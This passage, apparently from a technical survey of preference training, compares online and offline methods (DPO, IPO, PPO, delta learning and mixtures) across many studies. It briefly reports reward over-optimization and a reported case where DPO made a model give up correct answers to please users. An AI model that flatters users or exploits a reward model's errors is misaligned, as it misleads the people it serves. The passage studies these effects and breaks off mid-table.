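In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues measured this gap under controlled conditions and tried to explain it. They used four public preference datasets: one of summaries, one of helpful assistant responses, one of harmless assistant responses, and one from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots side by side.

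For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the original labels. A preference model reads both responses together and outputs the probability that one is better, so it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. This "golden" model then relabelled every pair and replaced the human annotators for the rest of the experiment, giving them a known standard of true quality.

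The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, the team first trained a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on the same pairs. The online policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, the small preference model picked the better one, and the policy trained on the result. Both policies used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO:

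$$\Big(\beta\,\big[g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\big]-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2.$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log-ratios widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap, which is 5 when $\beta=0.1$. Before preference training, the team fine-tuned the policy on both responses from every pair in all four datasets, so it already wrote text much like the data when preference training began.

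The experiments measured quality as the win rate against a fixed baseline policy on 2,048 prompts, with the golden model as judge. The results were plotted against the KL divergence from the starting policy, because otherwise one method could look better just by having moved further. Both methods showed over-optimization, with win rates that rose and then fell as the divergence grew. At the same divergence, the online policy generally won more often, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two.

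The offline method had two advantages in this comparison. The team tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for it, but only one configuration for the online method. The offline labels also came directly from the golden model, while the online labels came from a smaller, less accurate imitation of that model.

### Five explanations put to the test

#### Coverage

An online policy trains on responses from every stage of its own development, which cover a wider range of text than the original dataset. To test whether this range explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting point and data lead to the same updates. The team confirmed this, although losing just one or two batches made the learning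 curves diverge.

They then shuffled the order of the pairs. The prompts, responses, labels and coverage stayed the same, but the policy no longer trained on each pair when it was likely to generate those responses. On most of the datasets, the shuffled run did little better than ordinary offline training. Light shuffling did not hurt performance but heavier shuffling did, so the responses do not have to come from the very latest policy.

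The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled run came much closer to the online one, so coverage could explain most of the gap on that dataset. Even then, a developer couldn't use the shuffled dataset to avoid online training, because collecting it requires a complete online run.

The coverage theorems describe what can be determined from a dataset. The shuffling experiment shows that a policy can still learn little when it is trained on the right data.

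#### Response quality

To test whether the original datasets contained too many mediocre responses, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, write both responses to each prompt. They then labelled the pairs with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting policy.

This contradicts the usual theory of offline preference learning, which predicts that the best policy will outperform the one that generated the data. Here it performed far worse. The theory assumes that every possible response has some probability of appearing in the data, and Tang and colleagues suggest that this assumption fails. A comparison between two excellent answers contains no evidence that either is better than the ordinary answers the starting policy produces.

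#### Classification accuracy

An offline policy implicitly scores responses, so it can be used to classify preference pairs. If preference models classified these pairs better, online training might benefit from their more accurate signal. The small preference models were more accurate, reaching about 70% to 90% on their training data, while offline policies of the same size peaked at around 70%. Tang and colleagues suggest that comparing the likelihoods of two whole responses is harder to optimise than outputting one number. Their preference model also had the advantage of processing both responses at once.

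But among offline policies, accuracy at classifying pairs in the preference dataset had little correlation with win rate. Online policies wrote better responses than offline ones, although their accuracy on the same dataset stayed at or below 50%, no better than guessing. An online policy trains on pairs from a distribution that changes with every update, so it has little chance to learn to classify any fixed dataset well.

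None of the policies could reliably rank their own samples either. If a consistent ranking of responses exists, the theoretically optimal policy would rank its own samples perfectly, so every policy in the study was probably far from optimal.

#### The loss function

IPO and DPO are contrastive losses: they raise the probability of one response relative to another. To check whether this caused the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues switched to a loss that only imitates the preferred response in each pair. The gap remained on two of the three datasets tested here and nearly disappeared on the third, Chatbot Arena.

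When the policy was trained only to imitate preferred responses, however, shuffled data from an online run worked about as well as the online run itself. The order of the data seems to matter mainly for contrastive losses, while coverage seems to explain more of the gap under imitation.

#### Model size

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same small preference model. Larger policies reached higher peak performance, but online training still did better than offline training. On two of three datasets, the shuffled runs caught up considerably as the policies grew. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly, and the team could not tell whether it would eventually catch up fully. The paper acknowledges that all of these models were well behind the best of their time.

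### Fixed data close to the starting policy

The same team then looked for properties that make a fixed dataset work better. They built three new datasets from the same prompts, each with different writers for the two responses. The original dataset can serve as a fourth case because the starting policy had learned to imitate both responses in each pair.

| Writers of the two responses | Result of offline training |
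|---|---|
| Original data, similar to the starting policy on both sides | Among the best |
| Starting policy and online policy after 800 steps | Among the best; the order of these two varies by dataset |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, twice | Little improvement on the starting policy |

Training pairs helped when at least one response came from the starting policy, but pairing a good response with a much better one did not help if the starting policy was unlikely to write either. Tang and colleagues interpret this to mean that data containing the starting policy's responses is on-policy at the beginning of training, so the policy can make at least one solid improvement before the data becomes stale.

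They also found that the preferred responses in the original dataset became less likely over time under all the policies, and that the drop was largest for the offline policies. Offline training often raised its classification accuracy by lowering the probability of both the preferred and rejected responses, but lowering the rejected one more.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters on responses it had written itself, and both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely. When they trained the larger Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They attribute the difference to the model's capacity and to how similar the paired responses are. UltraFeedback often pairs a response from a strong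 model with one from a weaker model. Two samples from the same policy are more alike, so it is harder to make one less likely without doing the same to the other.

### Three accounts of the gap

#### A sampling distribution that moves with the policy

Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling itself is essential, and a small example shows how it could matter. Suppose a policy writes responses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the dataset contains only comparisons of B and C, with C preferred. An update that doubles the weight of C and halves that of B leaves weights of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.2. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives probabilities of about 0.63, 0.16 and 0.21, so A has become more likely even though no comparison involved it.

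If A is a poor response, further training on the same pairs can't reveal this. When the policy samples its own pairs, 48% of them contain exactly one A, and a competent reward model will usually score the other response higher. Sampling focuses training on the responses the policy is currently likely to produce, including those that earlier updates accidentally made more likely.

Swamy and colleagues object that this does not explain where the improvement comes from. The labels on the new samples come from a reward model trained on the old data. In principle, one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling from the policy.

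#### Judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose instead that reward models are easier to learn than policies. In their maze example, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the goal without going through a wall. A policy has to choose the right direction in every cell, and learning to do that directly from comparisons requires data about every cell.

Writing text one token at a time has a similar structure. If we leave out the reference policy and set $\beta=1$, the best policy for a reward $r$ chooses the next token $a$ after a partial response $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

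$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a} e^{r(x,y)}.$$

The reward model only has to score finished responses, but the policy's preference for a single token has to summarise the scores of every response that could follow from it. A simple $r$ can therefore produce a very complicated $Q$, which DPO tries to learn directly from the pairs.

This result doesn't contradict Swamy and colleagues' theorem that the two methods share the same best solutions given perfect optimisation, because the theorem doesn't cover which solution a real network finds from limited data. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. On this account, the reward model learns a simple scoring function that fits the data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple scoring functions, whereas DPO searches among all policies.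 Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would match reinforcement learning if it could be restricted in the same way, but the only practical way they know to do this is to train a reward model first.

For their experiments they used Pythia models on TL;DR summaries and kept the DPO loss, the starting model and the hyperparameters the same throughout. For online DPO, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the original preference pairs ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the following win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as judge and averaged over three runs:

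| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not given |
| Online DPO on samples from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO on samples from that policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Several other results fit their account. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good as larger ones at choosing the best of several summaries, which suggests that the scoring task is simple. Reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained on the same data did. At 1.4 billion parameters, the validation likelihood was 0.593 for a reward model, 0.567 for a policy trained without a reference, and 0.526 for DPO. The models with higher likelihoods were also better at selecting summaries from new samples.

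The account also predicts that the advantage will vanish when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and a round of online DPO raised it only to 23.2%. In another test, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a hidden reference summary appear in the response in the right order. A perfect judge would need to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354.

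The results of both tests have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, which would also make the gap smaller. With ROUGE-L, a reward model can't infer the hidden text from the post, so its reward is uninformative, and no method benefits much from sampling against such a reward.

#### Pushing down what the policy writes

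Tajwar and colleagues separate on-policy sampling from what they call the negative gradient, the part of an update that lowers the probability of a response. DPO has a negative gradient but doesn't sample from the policy. Some methods sample from the policy but only imitate the best responses. PPO samples from the policy and also has a negative gradient, because it lowers the probability of responses that score below average.

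The analysis distinguishes covering from seeking. Imitating good responses tends to cover them all by spreading probability over them, while on-policy sampling and negative gradients favour seeking, which moves the policy quickly towards a few high-scoring responses. When a negative gradient takes probability from a bad response, that probability goes disproportionately to the responses that were already most likely under the policy. Combining the two methods can therefore move the policy quickly, while new samples show whether the responses that gained probability are good.

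Experiments with artificial rewards based on response length tested when fresher samples, drawn from a more recent version of the model, improve training. When the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the starting policy rarely produced, fresher samples led to faster learning and better results. The advantage grew when the preference data also came from a different distribution than the starting policy's. When the reward favoured responses of average length, which the starting policy already produced, the freshness of the samples made almost no difference.

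DPO on the policy's own samples did best in the first two settings, ahead of offline DPO, PPO and methods that imitate the best samples. In the third, all the methods performed similarly. Combining on-policy sampling with a negative gradient therefore helps more than using either alone, but the benefit of each depends on how far the policy has to move from its starting point. On-policy sampling also helped without a negative gradient. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, a method that only imitates its own samples, weighted by reward, improved when the samples came from a more recent version of the policy.

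The policy can train on each sample more than once, within limits. PPO performed about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, because it ignores samples whose probability has changed too much. A method that imitated the best samples improved with two updates per batch but got worse with many more updates.

### Evidence that could separate them

These accounts make different predictions about data sampled all at once from the starting policy. Such data should give little advantage over the original dataset if the distribution has to keep moving, but it should help if a simple judge is enough. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, it raised the smaller model's win rate from 49.7% to 56.1%, so a gain does not require continual resampling.

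Besides a simple judge, closeness to the starting policy could also explain the gain. The original TL;DR pairs came from a variety of models, so the new samples were closer to that policy, a property that helped in Tang and colleagues' tests of fixed data. In one control, Swamy and colleagues built a new preference dataset entirely from the starting model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO on this dataset reached 56.8%, and online DPO on samples from the starting model reached 58.8%, according to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Online DPO's advantage had shrunk from 6.4 points to 2.0. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from using responses close to the starting policy.

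A second round helped more, raising the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%. In this round, the policy from offline DPO generated new summaries and was trained on the reward model's rankings of them. The gain fits the moving-distribution account, but it also fits the idea that DPO had failed to extract all the information in the reward model. The second round also used the DPO policy as its reference, so the result could drift further from the starting model. On the original data, the larger model did slightly better with samples from the starting model than with a second round.

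Tang and colleagues' results with shuffled data are harder for the judging account to explain. A preference model labeled all of the data, which covered a wide range of responses, but contrastive offline training still made poor use of those labels. Most plausibly, the two accounts explain different steps. A reward model can learn more from a limited set of comparisons than a policy can, and on-policy sampling makes it easier for the policy to learn what the reward model has learned. Negative gradients affect how quickly the policy does so.

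Other proposed explanations have less support. Swamy and colleagues tested the idea that extra samples make the optimisation problem easier by nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO, but gained only about half a point. They also argue that better control of the KL divergence can't fully explain online training's advantage, since their online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation.

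A more decisive test would have the reward model relabel the original pairs, without any new responses, and train offline on the result. An improvement would support the judging account, since only the labels would have changed. Another would increase the number of human comparisons, because under the judging account, the gap should disappear with unlimited data. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues varied the dataset size and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points, larger than in the later figures above. They infer that closing the gap in summarization would require far more data than they had.

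### Fresh human labels

In all of these comparisons, the judge gets no new information about preferences as the policy changes. Tang and colleagues found that their small preference model became less accurate on the online policy's responses as training went on, because the responses looked less and less like the model's training data. They consider this a partial explanation for over-optimization. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes the same problem in a reward model trained on the initial policy's output. Most of those responses earn low rewards, so the model's scores become unreliable for very good ones.

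*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of fresh labels as a remedy, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Annotators chose the best of four responses. In the offline version, all the responses came from the original model. In the online version, annotators also judged responses from the policy as it trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Each time, the reward model started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. The schedule required three quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point of training.

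For TL;DR summaries, annotators preferred the policy trained with online data to the offline policy 71% of the time, and the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. Online data made no clear difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a text with positive sentiment or with vivid physical description. With 5,000 comparisons for each method, annotators split 50–50 on sentiment and favoured online data 52–48 on description.

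The style tasks may have been too easy to show an effect. Using 20,000 offline comparisons instead of 5,000 also made almost no difference, so the reward model apparently had enough information already. The policy also had less to learn on these tasks, as in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments with average-length responses.

Fresh labels also reflect annotators' habits. The summarization policies in Ziegler and colleagues' study mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the team suspected that some annotators used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. When choosing among four summaries, the researchers agreed with the hired annotators only 46% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. More frequent labelling keeps the reward model current with annotators' choices, but it can't correct a shortcut they keep using.

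Anthropic's researchers applied the idea to a general assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collecting a new round of comparisons before each retraining. They used crowdworkers' choices to rate the models with Elo, a chess system that ranks players by the results of individual games. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* cites this project and Llama 2 as evidence that repeated collection significantly improves models in human evaluations. But the iterated assistant was trained with about 20% more data and better hyperparameters than the one trained on the static dataset, so the difference in their ratings can't be attributed to fresh labels alone.

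The source of the data may also have affected which models benefited. Anthropic's preference training tended to improve large models on standard benchmarks and make small ones worse. The researchers note that this may be partly because they collected the comparisons with 52-billion-parameter models, so the responses were closer to what their largest models would write. Asghari and colleagues' 2026 comparison of offline, periodic and online collection better isolates the effect of timing, but it used simulated annotators.

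## When fixed data or other models' responses work better

Sampling from the current policy helps only if the policy sometimes generates a response worth learning from. A weak policy may generate two poor answers to nearly every prompt, and comparing them shows little about what a good answer looks like. Fixed data from stronger models contains better answers, so it can be the better choice for a weak policy.

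### Weak policies and fixed data

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested this with three models from 2023 and 2024. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences, while Zephyr-7B and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 had received only supervised fine-tuning. Each model went through two rounds of DPO, training in each round on either fixed pairs from UltraFeedback or pairs of its own responses to the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of data, replacing UltraFeedback's original GPT-4 labels, so the responses came from different sources but had the same judge.

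The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

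Llama-3 gained about three times as much from training on its own responses (on-policy data) as from the fixed data. Zephyr did better with the fixed data at first, but after one round of training on it, on-policy data added 12.5 points, while more fixed data added only 3.0. Phi-2 got worse with on-policy data, both at the start and after a round of training on fixed data.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy rarely writes anything the judge would score highly, so it needs diverse data to learn what the judge rewards. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can find good responses by sampling, and the quality of the pairs matters more than their diversity. This may be why on-policy training worked better from the start in Tang and colleagues' experiments, where the policies had first learned to imitate the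 dataset.

To separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of which model wrote the data, the team trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3. These were off-policy for Zephyr, but less diverse than the UltraFeedback pairs and, according to GPT-4 Turbo, of higher quality. Training on them first added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After one round on UltraFeedback, training on them added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on UltraFeedback. The ranking of the two datasets therefore reversed, even though neither was on-policy.

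This is less conclusive than it looks. The second round on UltraFeedback repeated pairs that Zephyr had already seen, whereas the Llama-3 pairs were new, so repetition may explain some of the reversal. "Diversity" here means only the difference between the log-probabilities that a model gives to the two responses in a pair. Zephyr's own responses still beat Llama-3's by four points in the second round, so quality can't be the only thing that mattered by then.

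#### A test for when to switch

Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing between the two kinds of data, which takes only about 3% of the compute of one training epoch. For each of 2,000 held-out prompts, the judge compares two responses from the policy with two from the fixed dataset, making four comparisons. If the policy's responses win more than half of all the comparisons, they recommend training on-policy, and otherwise on the fixed data. The result depends on the judge and the dataset, so the same model can be in different stages with different data.

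The original Llama-3 won 62% of its comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. After a round on fixed data, Zephyr won 66%, correctly indicating that it would gain more from on-policy data than from fixed data. After a round of on-policy data, Zephyr won 58%, but fixed data still improved it by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for on-policy data.

With two further models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test picked the better data for DPO from 14 of 15 starting points. This is limited evidence for the test, because Zephyr was the only model that crossed the boundary. The other four stayed on one side, so a fixed choice of data for each of them would have done just as well. Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia also never reached a win rate of 10%. At a 5% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error is about 0.8 points, and some of the differences between their runs are no larger than that.

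The test failed badly once with SLiC-HF, a different preference loss. After a round of training on fixed data, the test indicated that Llama-3 should use on-policy data, but the win rate then fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

### Delta learning

Fixed pairs can help even when neither response is better than what the policy already writes. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that preference training depends mainly on the difference in quality between the two responses (the "delta") and much less on how good either one is. If so, a policy can learn from that difference how to improve, and then write better responses than either one in the pair.

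They first showed this with a trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81, with almost every word turned into a heading. When the preferred response had fewer headings than the other, the average fell to 1.1, and when both had three, it barely changed. DPO trained the model to keep adding headings well beyond the three in the preferred responses, which is useful if more is better but harmful if there is a right amount.

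The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. Its developers had built their preference data using responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had two small models from the same family write the responses, and always labelled the larger model's response as better.

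| Preference data | Preferred writer's own score | Tülu's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks. Training on responses from the best pair of small models worked as well as training on the original data, although the stronger model in the pair was only about as good as the model being trained. Labeling the larger model's response as the better one was also a reasonable substitute for using a judge. These labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average score of 62.9.

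Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. Two teachers label each example, and a student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's label. The student changes only when the teachers disagree, in which case exactly one of them is right, and more often than not it is the stronger one. On average, the updates therefore move the student towards the correct labels, even when it is already more accurate than both teachers. The updates also contain the teachers' mistakes, but when the data has many dimensions, those are mostly unrelated to the student's own. A limited amount of training therefore improves the student, but too much makes it learn the teachers' mistakes.

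Among 21 pairings of Qwen models, a larger quality gap gave better results until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter Qwen with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made Tülu worse. During those runs, Tülu became less likely to produce either the preferred or the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that training was suppressing good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than Tülu's own. Developers can use active selection to look for pairs with a large expected quality gap.

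The Allen Institute for AI used the method for its open Olmo 3 models. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), training the models further to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made them worse. The developers then paired Qwen3 32B's responses with ones from Qwen3 0.6B and trained with DPO. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, this stage raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8 to 75.1. Scores on the easier MATH benchmark and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, each fell by two points. The developers also found that stopping early was important, as one would expect from the classifier result.

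#### Learning the wrong difference

Two models differ in many ways besides quality, and DPO can learn any of those differences. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a serious case in Olmo 3. When they told the 7-billion-parameter model that its correct answers to factual questions were wrong, it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

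Only 11 examples in the DPO dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false claim. But in the delta-learning half of the data, Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred responses, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Training on that half alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced this to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. Training the model to imitate the preferred responses had less than half the effect of DPO, so most of the effect seems to come from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

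Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain why more data doesn't remove such side effects. Suppose the preferred writer uses some feature, such as a bulleted list, in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers, and the rejected writer in a fraction $p_r$. A rule that looks only at this feature, and guesses when both responses match, then identifies the preferred response with accuracy

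$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If the fractions are 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75% regardless of the number of pairs. With many writers and a judge, each writer's responses win some comparisons and lose others, so habits unrelated to quality tend to cancel out.

In pairs written by two Gemma models, the larger model's response was the longer one 87% of the time. In a dataset with many writers, the preferred response was longer in 55% of pairs. For one pair of models, a classifier that saw only formatting could perfectly separate the preferred and rejected answers to mathematics problems. Policies trained on a single pair of writers classified their training pairs much more accurately than policies trained on the dataset with many writers, but did worse on benchmarks.

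Curci and colleagues' benchmark results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, although both teams used prompts from the OLMo 2 preference data. Geng and colleagues raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 5.0 points with responses from one pair of small models, against 4.8 with the original data. Curci and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version and found a gain of 4.8 points with the original data but an average loss of 0.1 with single pairs. The two studies used different response-writing models, benchmarks and trained models, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. When Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models without using a judge, three of four policies did better than with single pairs, but still much worse than with the judged data.

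### The feedback loop with a stale reward model

On-policy sampling can also make labeling errors worse. If a reward model overrates some responses, training makes the model more likely to produce them, so they appear more often in the next samples. If the reward model stays the same, it overrates them again.

Suppose the reward model gives an extra 0.2 points to any answer that ends with an offer of further help, while people don't care either way, and the reference policy ends 5% of its answers like this. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the reward-minus-KL objective multiplies the odds of such an ending by $e^{0.2/0.1}\approx 7.4$, which raises its share to 28%. The share stays at 28% if the reference is fixed. But if each round uses the previous policy as its reference, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments, the share rises to 74% after two rounds and more than 95% after three.

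On-policy training can find responses that the reward model overrates and that are rare in any fixed dataset. A fixed dataset labelled by the same reward model has the same bias, but offline training doesn't sample new responses, so it doesn't find further errors.

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) give this as the reason for a result in Danish. They had EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, write 64 responses to each prompt, and scored them with a reward model trained on English preferences. Each pair combined the highest-scoring response with one about two standard deviations below the average. Offline DPO on these pairs raised the average score on seven Danish tests by about 0.6 points within 200 steps, and the gain held. Online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and fluctuated more.

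The "offline" responses here came from the starting model, so the experiment compares old and new samples from one model and doesn't test another model's responses. The online version also had only 16 responses per prompt to choose from, and the team tested it in one language and called the result "suggestive". A feedback loop should make the reward rise while quality falls, but the Danish scores hardly moved, which could equally mean that online DPO had learned very little.

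Over-optimization can occur without new samples, as it did in the offline runs of Tang and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues in 2024. A frozen reward model doesn't always cause it quickly either, since the on-policy summarization runs that Kim and colleagues reported in 2026 kept improving over five rounds.

#### When fresh labels help

Fresh labels break the loop if the judge doesn't share the reward model's error and the new labels cover the responses it overrates. In the example, people comparing answers with and without the offer of help would choose each about half the time. A reward model retrained on enough of these labels would drop the 0.2-point bonus, and the habit would stop spreading. If the trained policy had already become the reference, however, the habit's share would stay at 28% unless the developer went back to the original reference.

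The choice of which responses people label also matters. When 5% of responses contain the offer, about 95 of every 1,000 random pairs have it in exactly one response. When 28% contain it, about 400 pairs do. Labelling the current policy's responses therefore focuses on the errors that training has just amplified, while extra labels on the old responses would mostly miss them.

If the judge has the same bias as the reward model, fresh labels won't correct it, as may have happened with the copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries. An AI judge can have this problem too if it favors the same kinds of answer as the reward model it replaces.

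### Mixtures, schedules and staleness

Cost and time are also reasons to limit new sampling, particularly for agents that use outside tools. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *OffSeeker* that 50 steps of online reinforcement learning cost about $350 in search fees for an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching the web. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Instead, they had the fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, paired its best attempts with its worst, and trained it offline with DPO on about 21,000 pairs. This raised its score on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, from 24.2 to 26.6. A model of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning scored 31.8 on that test, but the offline model scored higher on GAIA, a broader test for assistants, at 51.5 to 47.6. The two models also had different training data, so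 these scores don't show how much online training would have added.

A simple compromise is to train on fixed data first and on-policy data afterwards. Zephyr reached 33.3% in this order and 22.2% in the reverse order. Llama-3 scored about four points higher with two on-policy rounds than when it started with fixed data, so starting with fixed data isn't better for every model.

Developers can also mix the two kinds of data within a round. HyPO uses fixed pairs for the preference loss and new samples only to control the KL divergence. MetaAPO, a method from Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, generates new pairs only for prompts where the fixed pair seems inadequate. It works in four steps:

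1. Compute how strongly the policy's implied scores agree with the label on each fixed pair.
2. Use a small neural network to turn this agreement into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Strong agreement normally gives a high weight.
3. With probability $1-w$, have the policy write eight new responses to the prompt. A reward model picks the best and worst as a new pair.
4. Train on both pairs for that prompt, multiplying the fixed pair's loss by $w$ and the new pair's by $1-w$.

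Every eight training steps, the method also updates the small network. The update raises the weight when the policy agrees more strongly with the label on the fixed pair than with the label on the new one, and lowers it when the reverse is true. Agreement is an indirect measure of usefulness, since training on a pair whose label the policy agrees with doesn't necessarily improve the policy's answers. Disagreement is ambiguous too, because the fixed label may be wrong or the two responses may be about equally good.

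On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 43.2% with MetaAPO, compared with 40.0% for online DPO and 25.2% for offline DPO. The method generated new responses for only 58% of prompts. Variants of it show where the gain came from:

| Version | Prompts with new responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MetaAPO | 58% | 43.2% |
| New responses for every prompt | 100% | 42.0% |
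| Prompts chosen by a fixed threshold | 53% | 42.9% |
| Prompts chosen at random | 50% | 38.5% |
| Equal weights for fixed and new pairs | 67% | 37.7% |

Choosing prompts well reduced sampling without lowering the win rate, but a fixed threshold did almost as well as the learned rule on this benchmark. The weights made a bigger difference. The choice of loss also mattered. SimPO, an offline method that drops the reference policy from DPO's formula, reached 38.2% with no new responses. The reduction in "annotation" means that less text was generated and scored. The reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, the same dataset that supplied the fixed pairs, so MetaAPO collected no new labels in these experiments. It also doesn't protect against errors in that reward model.

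It is unclear how old "on-policy" responses can be before they lose their value. In Sun and colleagues' second round, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from training on responses it had generated before the round began. The round used about 61,000 pairs in batches of 128, so the last responses were nearly 480 updates old when Zephyr trained on them. Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the responses every few updates worked about as well as refreshing them at every step, and both worked much better than never refreshing them. Light shuffling was also harmless in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

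A developer can track how much less likely the stored responses have become under the current policy, and generate new ones once the drop in probability is large. This is more useful than a general limit on the number of updates, because the amount that a policy changes in one update depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the loss. Tracking the drop takes almost no extra computation, since the training code already computes the responses' probabilities for the DPO loss.

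## Ambiguous comparisons: close calls, disagreement and ignorance

Many new labels contain little information, so they help little. For some pairs, a reward model predicts that judges will choose each response about half the time. This prediction can have different causes, which require different remedies.

### Four reasons for a prediction near one half

The table gives one pair for each reason. The prompts about the necklace, the database server and the generator come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of annotator disagreement. The metaphor prompt comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a study of how similar language models' answers are. The last row pairs a real wrong answer with an invented correct one.

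| Reason | Example pair | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | "Write a metaphor about time": two well-made versions of "time is a river" | Recording a tie; more labels add almost nothing |
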